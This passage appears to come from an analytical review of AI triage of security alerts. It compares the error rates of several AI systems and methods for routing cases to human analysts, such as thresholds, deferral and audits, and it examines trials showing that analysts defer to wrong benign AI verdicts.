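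The agent could also reach a correct verdict after an incomplete investigation. Security engineers had listed the facts a thorough investigator should discover beyond those in the alert. The agent found between 18% and 42% of them, depending on the type of attack.

Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with tier 2 analysts, who they say detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute these figures to "SOC operational data" but give no sample size, period or published source. They do not report that analysts investigated the same 794 cases. Operational records are also a poor basis for a detection rate, because a SOC can count only the missed attacks it later discovers. The comparison therefore does not establish that the agent outperforms analysts. That would require both to investigate the same cases with the same logs and similar time.

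### Why the results differ

The tests contained very different proportions of attacks, so the next table applies the error rates of four systems to 1,000 alerts that include ten attacks, the base rate used in the earlier examples.

| System | Attacks in its own test | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Alerts sent to analysts, per 1,000 | Benign verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
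| Direct-Prompt | 18% | 40.4% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 in 250 |
| AIDA | 18% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 21 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Gemini 4 without restrictions | 57% | 35.6% | 10.2% | 107 | 1 in 250 |
| AWS agent | 60% | 2.9% | 26.6% | 273 | 1 in 2,500 |

The base rate changes how useful a system is. The AWS agent's false alarms look tolerable in a test where most cases are attacks, but here analysts would receive 273 alerts to find fewer than ten attacks. The base rate does not explain why one system misses more attacks than another, because each miss rate is calculated only from attacks.

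The base rate also affects the value of review. With a $10,000 loss per miss and a 50% catch rate, review breaks even under the earlier formula when one verdict in 1,000 is wrong. Checking every benign verdict would therefore save money with Direct-Prompt or Gemini 4, but not with AIDA or the AWS agent. These error rates may not hold for a SOC's own alerts, which may look nothing like those in the tests.

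The studies also differed in how the AI got its evidence. AIDA and the approaches compared with it had to find their own evidence in the SIEM, while Canale's models, in the main test, received a prepared selection. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents 135 triage scenarios in which the agent receives the relevant files and can assume they are intact. These scenarios test whether an agent can interpret evidence, but not whether it can find it. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) made agents search 57 tables of logs, but it scored answers to questions about an attack rather than decisions to close or escalate alerts. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1.

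Error rates depend on the model, but a model's size and age don't reliably predict them. When the researchers ran AIDA with other models on 300 alerts, Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attacks, while the similarly small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Gemini 4 is much newer than GPT-4.1, but it closed over a third of the attack alerts in Canale's test. An error rate therefore applies to a particular model in a particular system, and a SOC that changes either has to measure it again.

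The studies also used different scoring rules. The AIDA study counted each alert separately, so dismissing one of the 126 alerts from the search for hidden pages was an error even if an analyst would have seen the other 125. SIR-Bench gave one verdict per incident, and Canale counted both alerts and attacks. The permitted answers also differed, since *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* let its system return "uncertain", while AIDA's Judge had to choose between attack and false alarm by the final round.

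Some tests are too small to show much about how often AI triage misses attacks. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an agent made no mistakes on six artificial alerts, four of which were attacks. Even a system that misses half of all attacks would catch all four about 6% of the time.

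## Choosing which cases reach an expert

Checking every benign verdict is seldom worth the effort when attacks are rare, so a SOC needs a way to choose which cases an analyst sees. The table lists five methods, which a SOC can combine.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked queue | A priority score for each open case | An order of work | Analysts run out of time before they reach a real attack |
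| Confidence threshold | The AI's estimate that an alert is malicious | Close the alert or send it to an analyst | The AI is confidently wrong |
| Learned deferral | Past results of the AI and of analysts on similar cases | The AI decides or an analyst decides | Past results are wrong or no longer apply |
| Active learning | Recent alerts and the model's scores | A batch for analysts to label, then an updated model | Bad or unrepresentative labels make the model worse |
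| Random audit | Alerts the AI has closed | An estimate of how many were misses | The sample is too small, or auditors overlook misses |

### Ranked queues

Ranking cases in a queue leaves them all open. Analysts start at the top and work down until their time runs out, so staffing determines how far they get. An attack ranked below that point gets no review, even though nobody decided to dismiss it.

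*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the system that ranks incidents for tens of thousands of Microsoft Defender customers. The system adapts BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents. It treats each incident as a list of components, such as the detection rules that fired, the attack techniques involved and any critical servers affected. To score an incident, it multiplies each component's rarity by its frequency and adds up the results.

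Rarity is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number of recent incidents across many customers and n is the number that contain the component. A component found in one in 1,000 incidents counts about three times as much as one found in one in ten. The frequency part rises with repetition but levels off. In an incident of average length, a component scores 1 if it occurs once and 2.5 if it occurs ten times. No component can score more than 3, so a noisy rule that fires hundreds of times can't push an incident to the top by itself.

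Customers' own detection rules may attach unusual tags to harmless alerts, so a rare component is not always urgent. Microsoft's security researchers therefore adjust the weights of individual components, mostly by lowering them.

To test the ranking, experts who could not see the scores went through the full queues of 1,000 organisations and chose the incidents to investigate first. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1% for ordering by severity and 13.7% for ordering by time. Without the researchers' adjustments, the system's figure was 79.3%, so the adjustments accounted for about a third of its improvement over ordering by severity. The test measured agreement with experts' priorities, not how many of the top incidents were attacks.

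After the launch, Freitas and colleagues compared the system's top ten incidents with the top ten by severity in 473,000 daily queues. In relative terms, analysts had opened the alert details of 5.8% more incidents from the system's list than from the severity list. The lists shared about 80% of their incidents. Among the incidents on only one list, analysts opened the system's choices 56% more often.

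This does not prove that the ranking was right. Analysts nearly always worked in the system's order, which put its choices at the top of their screens, where people are most likely to click. An analyst may also open an incident, find nothing and close it, which counts the same as opening a real attack. The researchers treat the result as evidence of engagement, not productivity. A stronger test would assign the two orders to queues at random, then compare how many confirmed attacks analysts found and how quickly.

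Risk-based alerting, a method popular among users of the Splunk SIEM, scores alerts partly by what else has happened to the same user or machine. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be too minor to investigate, but if all three occur on one computer within a day, they suggest malware and data theft.

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) report the first systematic evaluation of risk-based alerting, using eight alert datasets. They ranked alerts by combining five signals: severity, the number of other alerts close in time, the variety of rules those alerts triggered, rarity of the alert type, and irregular timing. For each dataset, they set the weights using only the other seven. On average, a randomly chosen attack alert had a 92% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen harmless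 one, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by severity alone.

That difference matters most to a team that can review only a few alerts. One dataset contained 51 attack alerts among 1,819. The top tenth of the combined ranking included 50 of the 51, while the top tenth by severity would have included about eight.

Rarity alone did no better than chance, probably because an attack such as a scan can set off many identical alerts. The best version of the method had to wait about half an hour because it also used alerts that arrived after the one it was scoring. When it used only earlier alerts, the 92% fell to 75%. An attacker who knew the method could leave long gaps between steps to keep the scores low. Only one of the eight datasets contained ordinary activity from a real company, so performance elsewhere may differ.

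### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule escalates an alert if the AI gives it at least a 50% chance of being malicious, and closes the rest. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* compares this threshold, and a stricter one of 70%, with its cost-based threshold of 9.1%. The cost-based rule also escalates alerts below 9.1% if the estimate is highly uncertain.

Sophos, which runs a SOC for other organisations, has used a threshold on live alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert. Its main inputs are analysts' decisions on similar alerts over the past day, week and month. In six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Sophos estimates that AACT wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation.

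A cost-based threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 10% of the alerts scored at 10% are malicious. The threshold applies to the chance of an attack, which is easy to confuse with confidence in a verdict. If an AI is 95% confident that an alert is benign, there is still a 5% chance of an attack. Under the 0.2% threshold from the earlier cost example, an analyst should see that alert and any other judged benign with less than 99.8% confidence. This rule requires very precise scores. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which routed cases to automatic handling or human review, found that a language model's own probability estimates were poorly suited to setting thresholds.

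A SOC can instead choose the threshold from test results. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for question answering. For each threshold, the method measures the error rate among the answers the system would accept and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the most permissive threshold that meets a target error rate. Its guarantee on the error rate holds only while new cases resemble the test cases, and attackers can change their tactics.

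In *PACT*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) show that a threshold chosen on training data can work badly on new data. They raised an alert classifier's threshold as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of its recall on the last part of the training data. On later events from the same dataset, false alarms fell from 27,023 to 28 per million harmless events, but average recall during periods with attacks also fell, from 89% to 34%. The training data contained only 100 malicious events, too few to show what later attacks would look like.

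A confidence threshold that applies only to attack verdicts doesn't catch real attacks that the model calls benign. In a simulation by Canale, the system isolated a user or machine at once if the model was at least 80% confident of an attack. It closed alerts that the model called benign and sent the rest to a person. Compared with human review of every alert, this cut the number of reviews from 76 to 6 a day. But it also cut the number of attacks contained from 32 to 17, because the system closed alerts from real attacks that the model had called benign.

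### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of how well the analyst would do. Some cases that confuse the AI also confuse people, and sending those to an expert takes time without improving the decision. Learning to defer tries to account for this with three costs for each case x:

- A(x), the expected loss from errors if the AI decides
- H(x), the expected loss from errors if an analyst decides
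- c(x), the cost of the analyst's time

The aim is to minimise the total of A(x) over the cases the AI keeps plus H(x) + c(x) over the cases it defers. The total is lowest when the system defers a case only if

A(x) > H(x) + c(x)

Suppose the AI's errors would cost $40 on average on each of two cases, and a review costs $5. If the analyst's errors would cost an average of $10 on the first case and $38 on the second, deferring to the analyst saves $25 on the first but loses $3 on the second, even though the AI is equally unreliable on both. When the analyst's job is to check benign verdicts, this comparison is the earlier break-even rule applied case by case.

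A SOC does not know these costs in advance, so the system has to learn from past cases in which the AI's answer, the analyst's answer and the truth are all known. Most such systems train a deferral rule once and then leave it fixed. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, propose a version that keeps learning while in use, called L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback). For each hourly batch of alerts, it works as follows:

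1. Four classifiers together give each alert one of five priorities: critical, high, medium, low or normal, where normal means harmless.
2. The system searches a store of alerts that an analyst has already judged. If it finds a match, it uses the analyst's priority and goes no further with that alert.
3. For each remaining alert, it works out which priority group in the store the alert most resembles, both feature by feature and overall.
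4. A second model, the deferral agent, uses these comparisons and the classifiers' priority to choose between accepting that priority and deferring to the analyst.
5. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority of each deferred alert, and the answer goes into the store.
6. The agent receives a reward and adjusts its choices to earn more in future. Deferring an alert that the classifiers had right earns −5. Deferring one they had wrong earns from 1, if the alert was really normal, up to 9, if it was critical. Accepting a priority earns 0.

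The rewards replace the costs in the formula. If only the immediate reward counts, deferring a possibly critical alert is worthwhile when the classifiers have more than a 5 in 14 (36%) chance of being wrong. In the earlier cost example, a check could pay for itself at an error rate below 1%. A SOC with similar costs would need to set much larger rewards for catching errors, which L2DHF allows.

Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of alerts, about 400 an hour, from two public datasets of network activity. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, and each review took from one minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. The table shows how often each method gave the right priority to the critical alerts it processed.

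| Method | UNSW-NB15 dataset | CICIDS2017 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixed rule: defer unless three of the four classifiers agree | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| L2DHF | 97.7% | 100% |

The researchers also tested the deferral agent without the classifiers, but it got through only about 9% of the critical alerts in each dataset.

The 100% in the table covers only the 63% of critical alerts that L2DHF processed before the analyst's time ran out. The rest kept the priority the classifiers had assigned. Across all critical alerts in CICIDS2017, about 86% ended up with the correct priority, still far above the 60% under the fixed rule. L2DHF's deferrals to the analyst fell from 16 to 10 an hour on UNSW-NB15 but stayed at 13 on CICIDS2017.

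The fixed rule's poor result is a reason for caution about using agreement between models as a measure of confidence. The simulated analyst never made a mistake, so whenever the rule gave an alert the wrong priority, at least three classifiers had agreed on it.

The experiment's main weakness is that its "analyst" was the correct label in the dataset, so H(x) was always zero and L2DHF could not learn which cases people get wrong. In a real SOC, an analyst's mistake would go into the store and override the classifiers every time the same alert came back. The researchers also excluded normal alerts in UNSW-NB15 from deferral because the classifiers were right about all of them. A SOC could not know beforehand that its classifiers would be right about these alerts, and wrongly dismissed attacks are among the errors it most needs a reviewer to find.

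### Active learning

Active learning selects cases whose labels should improve the model, and those labels may prevent more losses later than the reviews themselves prevent at the time. PACT, a system designed by Ndichu and colleagues, applies active learning to a classifier already in use. It monitors the classifier's scores and requests labels when the average score of newer events differs clearly from that of older ones. Detecting this shift requires no labels, but new software may cause it as easily as a new attack can.

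PACT then picks a batch from the last 5,000 events. Half are the events closest to the alert threshold, where the classifier's predictions are least certain, and half are the highest-scoring events, which are more likely to be malicious. Without the high-scoring events, nearly all the labels would be benign, and the classifier would learn little about attacks. Once analysts have labelled at least 32 events, PACT adds ten decision trees to the classifier and pauses for the next 2,000 events.

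Ndichu and colleagues replayed two public datasets. On AIT-ADS, 532 labels cut false alarms by 43%, from 9,532 to 5,467 per million harmless events. On BOTSv1, 382 labels cut them by 21%, from 27,023 to 21,271. On average, each label prevented about four false alarms on the first dataset and 50 on the second. The choice of events was crucial. When the researchers kept the trigger but selected events at random, the updated classifier flagged almost every harmless event in BOTSv1.

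On AIT-ADS, PACT made detection less even across periods. Average recall during periods with attacks was 72%, compared with 82% for the classifier without updates, although total missed attack events rose only from 41 to 45. On BOTSv1, the classifier missed 3,280 attack events with or without PACT, since most updates came outside the 47-minute attack. PACT is also unlikely to discover a type of attack that the classifier scores well below the threshold, because it rarely requests labels for such events.

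These tests again used the datasets' correct answers as labels. In *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning*, Kim, Dán and Zhu allow for analysts' mistakes. Their method selects the alerts whose investigation would reveal the most about whether an attack is under way, and gives analysts' answers less weight the more often analysts are wrong. In simulations, it detected attacks up to 79% faster than a method with fixed priorities. However, it assumes that the SOC has an estimate of its analysts' error rate and that this rate is the same for every alert.

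### When labels repeat the model's mistakes

Analysts' errors do more damage when they match the model's. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 alerts of one type benign, but 50 of them are attacks. Analysts who investigate independently and catch 80% of the errors will label 40 alerts malicious, so the next version of the model will be trained on data that labels 4% of these alerts as attacks. Analysts who rush or defer to the AI might catch only 5% of the errors and label two or three alerts malicious, which lowers the rate in the training data to about 0.25%.

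If the SOC closes every alert with less than a 1% chance of being an attack, its analysts will stop seeing alerts of this type. They will produce no new labels to correct the mistake, and the records will show that people confirmed the AI's verdicts.

AACT is exposed to this problem because it learns mainly from analysts' past decisions. When it wrongly closed an alert, this usually did little harm because another alert about the same security event still reached an analyst. The two exceptions in six months both resulted from analysts' labelling errors.

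Sophos removes automatically closed alerts from the training data, so AACT does not train directly on its own verdicts. But AACT shows analysts a threat score for each alert, and if an analyst just follows the score, the label adds no new information. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to labels that several analysts agree on for the same type of alert. Agreement is useful evidence only if the analysts did not all follow the same score, which is one reason to withhold benign verdicts from analysts until they have given their own.

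### Random audits

Every method so far can overlook an error that the AI makes confidently. A simple random audit gives every closed alert the same chance of a second look, whatever its score. It is mainly useful for estimating the miss rate, because an audit of 3,000 out of 96,000 closed alerts would include only about 3% of the misses.

Suppose that a share p of closed alerts are misses. The probability that n randomly chosen alerts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

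(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 300 clean reviews, a SOC can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 3,000 reviews for 0.1%. The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n if the auditors find one miss and to about 6.3/n if they find two.

This assumes that auditors recognise every miss they see. If they recognise only a share d of them, the bound after a clean audit becomes 3/(dn).

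| Clean reviews | Auditors catch 100% | Auditors catch 50% | Auditors catch 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

An audit by people who nearly always agree with the AI is almost useless, even if it finds no errors. To estimate how often auditors catch attacks the AI missed, a security operations centre can mix alerts from known attacks into the audit sample without telling the auditors which ones they are. The estimate will be too high if the planted attacks are easier to recognise than the ones the AI misses.

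When attacks are very rare, even perfect auditors may not notice a useless AI. Suppose that 100,000 alerts contain ten attacks and the AI closes every alert. Only 0.01% of its verdicts are wrong, so an audit of 3,000 would find no misses about 74% of the time. To measure recall, the SOC also needs to test the AI on known attacks.

A simple random sample may also contain few examples of uncommon alert types. Sophos addresses this by sampling within each type. It used these reviews to estimate that AACT closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation. Because this error rate is a share of alerts needing investigation, it is not comparable with a 3/n bound. A SOC that samples this way has to weight each type by its share of all closed alerts when it calculates an overall rate.

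Separate guarantees for each type would require far too many reviews. Sophos's six-month dataset had 4,002 types, and 300 reviews of each would come to 1.2 million, about as many as all the alerts in the dataset. A SOC could group similar types, or audit most heavily where a miss would do the most damage.

Audits also compete with other reviews for analysts' time. A team that sets aside ten reviews a day for audits will complete 300 in a month but need ten months to complete 3,000. If the SOC changes its model or its logging during that time, the earlier reviews no longer describe the system it is using.

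## How an AI verdict changes what analysts catch

A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict before examining a case may catch fewer of the AI's errors than one who starts from the evidence. Microsoft ran the most direct test of this in security work, a randomised trial of an agent that triages phishing emails. Bono reports that the agent's verdicts made analysts better at clearing harmless emails but much worse at spotting attacks the agent had called harmless.

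### Microsoft's phishing trial

The agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Microsoft recruited 167 outside security analysts to do the same job and assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) worked through 25 emails in random order with no AI help.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasons. The emails the agent called malicious came first.
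- The blind group (59) received emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted ten misses and five false alarms to see how analysts would respond to errors. To create a miss, Bono relabelled a malicious email as benign and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless one. For example, an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

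Each analyst's queue contained one planted miss, one planted false alarm, and 23 emails that the agent had labelled correctly, including four attacks. The agent's malicious verdicts were therefore right 80% of the time and its benign verdicts 95% of the time, and the instructions gave the aware group both figures. Pay depended on each analyst's speed multiplied by accuracy, compared with the other participants. Identifying an attack earned four points, and identifying a harmless email earned one.

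### Where the time savings came from

In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of their time. Bono calculated this for resolve-benign, the rule Microsoft's product follows. Under this rule, the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. Nobody in the trial worked this way, so Bono took the aware group, which had triaged all 25 emails, and combined that group's decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

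About 83% of the gain came from hiding the emails judged benign, and 17% from seeing the verdicts and explanations. About one email in eight was malicious, so an analyst who reads only attacks finds more of them per minute even without reading any better. The gain is smaller when attacks are common or the agent makes mistakes. It drops to 3.1 times if 20% of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%.

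*Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, restates the trial's result as a claim that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". That is impossible on the trial's figures, because the control group already found 79% of the attacks.

Resolve-benign raised the share of attacks caught to 88% when the agent was faultless, but the share fell to 70% when the agent had 80% recall. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates the fall at four percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that productivity rises without reducing protection. But the trial is too small to establish whether recall stays within about three points of the manual level, which was one of its stated questions.

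### Deference to benign verdicts

The table shows how often analysts misjudged emails, grouped by the agent's verdict. The control group never saw these verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 48% | 54% |
| Benign, correctly | 35% | 14% |
| Benign, wrongly | 17% | 46% |

Correct benign verdicts helped the aware group avoid many false alarms, but wrong ones led it to miss 46% of the planted attacks, compared with 17% in the control group. Given the group sizes, that is about 26 of 56 analysts against nine of 52, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) feared that analysts would miss attacks by relying too much on AI.

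Wrong malicious verdicts did not significantly change analysts' error rate. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept malicious verdicts without checking them, and adds that the aware group spent 53% longer than the control group on malicious emails. The error result is uncertain because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and a standard calculation from the group sizes puts the effect of the wrong verdict anywhere from a 13-point decrease in the error rate to a 24-point increase. The extra time may reflect inexperience, because the aware group saw most of its malicious emails at the start, when people are still learning the task.

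These rates imply that the control group judged about 68% of the emails in a queue correctly, the aware group 83% and the agent alone 92%. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same ordering on average in tasks where the AI was the stronger partner. The aware group's gain over the control group came entirely from fewer false alarms, because both groups caught about 4.1 of the five attacks in each queue. The agent alone caught four.

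### Should analysts read what the agent has cleared?

Bono argues that there is little point in showing analysts emails the AI has judged benign, because they will probably agree with the verdict. The next table applies the trial's rates to 100 benign verdicts, five of which are wrong. The times come from the paper's averages for harmless emails. The paper labels these averages as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.

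| Who reads the 100 emails | Attacks caught, of 5 | Harmless emails flagged, of 95 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (resolve-benign) | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 2.7 | 13 | 3 hours |
| Analysts without the AI | 4.2 | 33 | 4 hours |

Even the deferential analysts catch more than half of the attacks that resolve-benign would let through. For each attack they catch, they spend a little over an hour reading and raise about five false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed attack does serious damage.

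The case for resolve-benign therefore depends mainly on how often the agent is wrong. According to Bono, 80% precision and recall are close to what Microsoft measured internally on large samples. At those rates, about one benign verdict in 37 would be wrong if attacks were as common as in the trial's pool. Analysts who saw the verdicts would spend about two hours and raise nine false alarms for each attack they found. If only one benign verdict in 1,000 were wrong, they would spend about 56 hours and raise about 260 false alarms per attack found. Closing the emails unread is much easier to defend at the lower error rate. It is also easier to defend if missed attacks do little harm. Some may do little harm because at least one recipient was suspicious enough to report the email, although colleagues who received the same message may not have been suspicious.

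Bono also assumes that analysts will defer to the AI, but they may defer because they see its verdict first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A SOC could hide the verdict while analysts judge the emails the AI cleared, then compare the two answers. If these analysts performed like the control group, they would catch about 1.5 more attacks per 100 emails than analysts who saw the verdict, but would also raise 20 more false alarms.

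That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. The ratio rises to about 70 if 1% of benign verdicts are wrong, and to about 720 if 0.1% are. If a missed attack costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, as in the earlier value formula example, withholding the verdict is worthwhile only when more than about 0.14% of benign verdicts are wrong. Below that rate, the extra false alarms cost more than the attacks that analysts would otherwise miss.

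However, the control group's catch rate may not apply to this kind of review, because a fifth of its emails were attacks. People who read only cleared emails would see far fewer attacks and might look less carefully. The blind group is a better comparison, since the agent had cleared its last 20 emails and the group saw no verdicts. Bono uses this group to break down the productivity gain but does not report how many planted misses it caught. Without that figure, readers cannot separate the effect of seeing a benign verdict from the effect of encountering an attack late, among a long run of harmless emails.

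### How far the trial's numbers generalise

Ten planted misses are a small sample of attacks, and only five or six analysts in each group would have read each one. A few unusually convincing emails could therefore have affected the result.

They also differ from real misses because the agent had originally recognised all of these attacks. The emails that fool the agent in practice may be harder for people too, in which case both groups' catch rates are overestimates. The explanations were also borrowed, whereas real ones would refer to details of the email itself, which might make them more persuasive or might reveal the error. In *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were right.

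Microsoft's control group had a high false-alarm rate, flagging 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people who sorted 146 emails each without help flagged 11% of the legitimate ones and missed 25% of the phishing. The design of Microsoft's trial may explain part of the gap, since the pay scheme gave four times as many points for an attack and every email had already looked suspicious to an employee. Analysts who already raise fewer false alarms have less to gain from seeing the verdict.

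Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. Removing people because of their results can distort a randomised comparison, but the aware and control groups lost similar numbers (three and four), and Bono reports that the exclusions did not change the overall findings.

Microsoft designed and ran the trial and sells the product, which is a reason to be careful with the recommendation based on the finding about planted misses. Microsoft's interest does not explain the finding itself, which is unfavorable to an AI assistant. Microsoft has since extended the agent, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts, including suspicious inbox rules like the forwarding rule in the 02:14 example. The agent closes the alerts it judges to be false alarms in the same way. The trial tested only emails, where most of the evidence is in the message, so it provides little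 evidence about alerts that require a search through other systems.

### The Cloud Security Alliance experiment

Analysts may also use an AI for longer investigations, where it can save more work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, studied such investigations in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). It had 148 people with varying SOC experience investigate two alerts that had already passed triage. One concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud, and the other a series of failed logins. Participants were randomly assigned to investigate either with an agent made by Dropzone AI or manually with standard security tools.

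According to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025), analysts with AI were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second. The accuracy gains are hard to reconcile with the scores in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), which gives 97% with AI against 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% against 81% on the second. Those are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The press release's accuracy figures may measure only part of the task, because Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes them as accuracy "in identifying required actions". Elsewhere, however, Dropzone AI describes them as the chance of reaching the correct conclusion.

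The AI also seems to have helped people stay thorough. Between the first alert and the second, the completeness of their investigations fell by 16% with AI and by 29% without it.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about over-reliance. An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict can feel as sure as one who has worked out the right answer, so the confidence ratings of 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 in both groups are weak support for Virtualization Review's view that the gains came from real efficiency. The study covered alerts where a person has to validate a malicious finding, and the published results describe no case in which Dropzone's agent was wrong, so someone who copied its conclusions without reading the evidence might have scored very well.

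The Alliance says that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project without influencing its content. Dropzone is less accurate in its own promotion. It advertises that 94% of "skeptical" analysts became advocates of AI, but participants' average attitude to AI was already 8.6 out of 10 before they began.

### Trusting the AI too much and too little

A reviewer can also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counted how often people who were not security analysts made this mistake, and how often they followed an AI that was wrong. Thirty-four people from varied backgrounds decided whether emails were phishing, and 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity decided whether records of network traffic showed an intrusion, which none of them had done before. Everyone judged half their cases alone and half with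 a chatbot they could question. The chatbot used Llama 2 7B for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic, both much weaker than current models.

| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Model alone | 60% | 100% |
| Phishing | People alone | 73% | 91% |
| Phishing | People with the model | 77% | 94% |
| Intrusion | Model alone | 100% | 50% |
| Intrusion | People alone | 73% | 59% |
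| Intrusion | People with the model | 78% | 75% |

People working with the model had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, than people or the model alone in both tasks. The conversations show that people corrected a wrong answer after the model gave the right one in 14 cases in each task. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in eight phishing cases and six intrusion cases, about a third of the cases where the model could have helped them. Over-reliance was less common, with people giving up a right answer for the model's wrong one in three phishing cases and five intrusion cases.

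The models were right far more often than they were wrong, so these counts do not mean that under-reliance is the bigger problem. GPT-4 gave incorrect answers in only about six of the 48 intrusion sessions (13%), so five reversals from right to wrong is a lot. Llama 2 gave about 12 incorrect replies in the phishing task, but there were only three such reversals. Participants in that task may have resisted it more because they had their own sense of what a suspicious email looks like. They were more likely to follow a reply that sounded certain.

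The study used only six emails and four traffic records, so the scores for the models alone mean very little. GPT-4's 50% recall, for example, means it found one of two intrusions. Everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first and then with the model, so practice could account for some of the improvement. In the phishing task, half of the design reversed that order, and people still did better with the model.

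In an even smaller comparison, students with AI also did better on easy questions. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave security tasks to 11 master's students without AI and ten with it. When shown one legitimate email, 88% of the students with AI recognised it as legitimate, compared with 18% of those without. But on a hard question about matching defences to threats, several students with AI chose the wrong defence.

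### Does expertise protect against deference?

Many of Microsoft's participants accepted wrong benign verdicts even though they were professionals. Bono does not report whether the more experienced ones did so less often. Analysts with less than a year in the job found more of the attacks overall, with recall eight to nine percentage points higher than the others. Bono suggests this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their time on reported phishing. If that is right, recent practice at a particular task matters more than seniority, and a SOC should not assume that its most senior analyst is the best person to check the agent's verdicts on emails.

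Knowledge of the subject may still make people more willing to question an AI. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested 139 people with security knowledge who had to decide which internet domains to block. Those who received explanations of the AI's decisions trusted it less afterwards, apparently because they had their own criteria and could see where the AI's differed. They performed no better, though, and lower trust helps only if people distrust the verdicts that are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that how strong automation bias is depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a catch rate measured in one SOC may not hold in another.

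### Designs that can detect over-reliance

An experiment can measure over-reliance only if it includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong and compares people who saw the wrong answer with people who did not. Microsoft's trial does this, but the published results of the Cloud Security Alliance experiment do not include such a comparison. Researchers can also see who changed their mind, and in which direction, by recording each person's answer before and after the AI gives its own, as some conversations in Tariq and colleagues' study allowed. But this method makes people commit to an answer first, which may reduce the deference the experiment is trying to measure.

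*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of advice on 489 members of an online panel. Some received generic advice about phishing, some received advice about each email that was always accurate, and others received realistic advice about each email that was sometimes wrong. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the errors. Advice about the specific email worked better than generic advice, but errors in it could lower people's accuracy.

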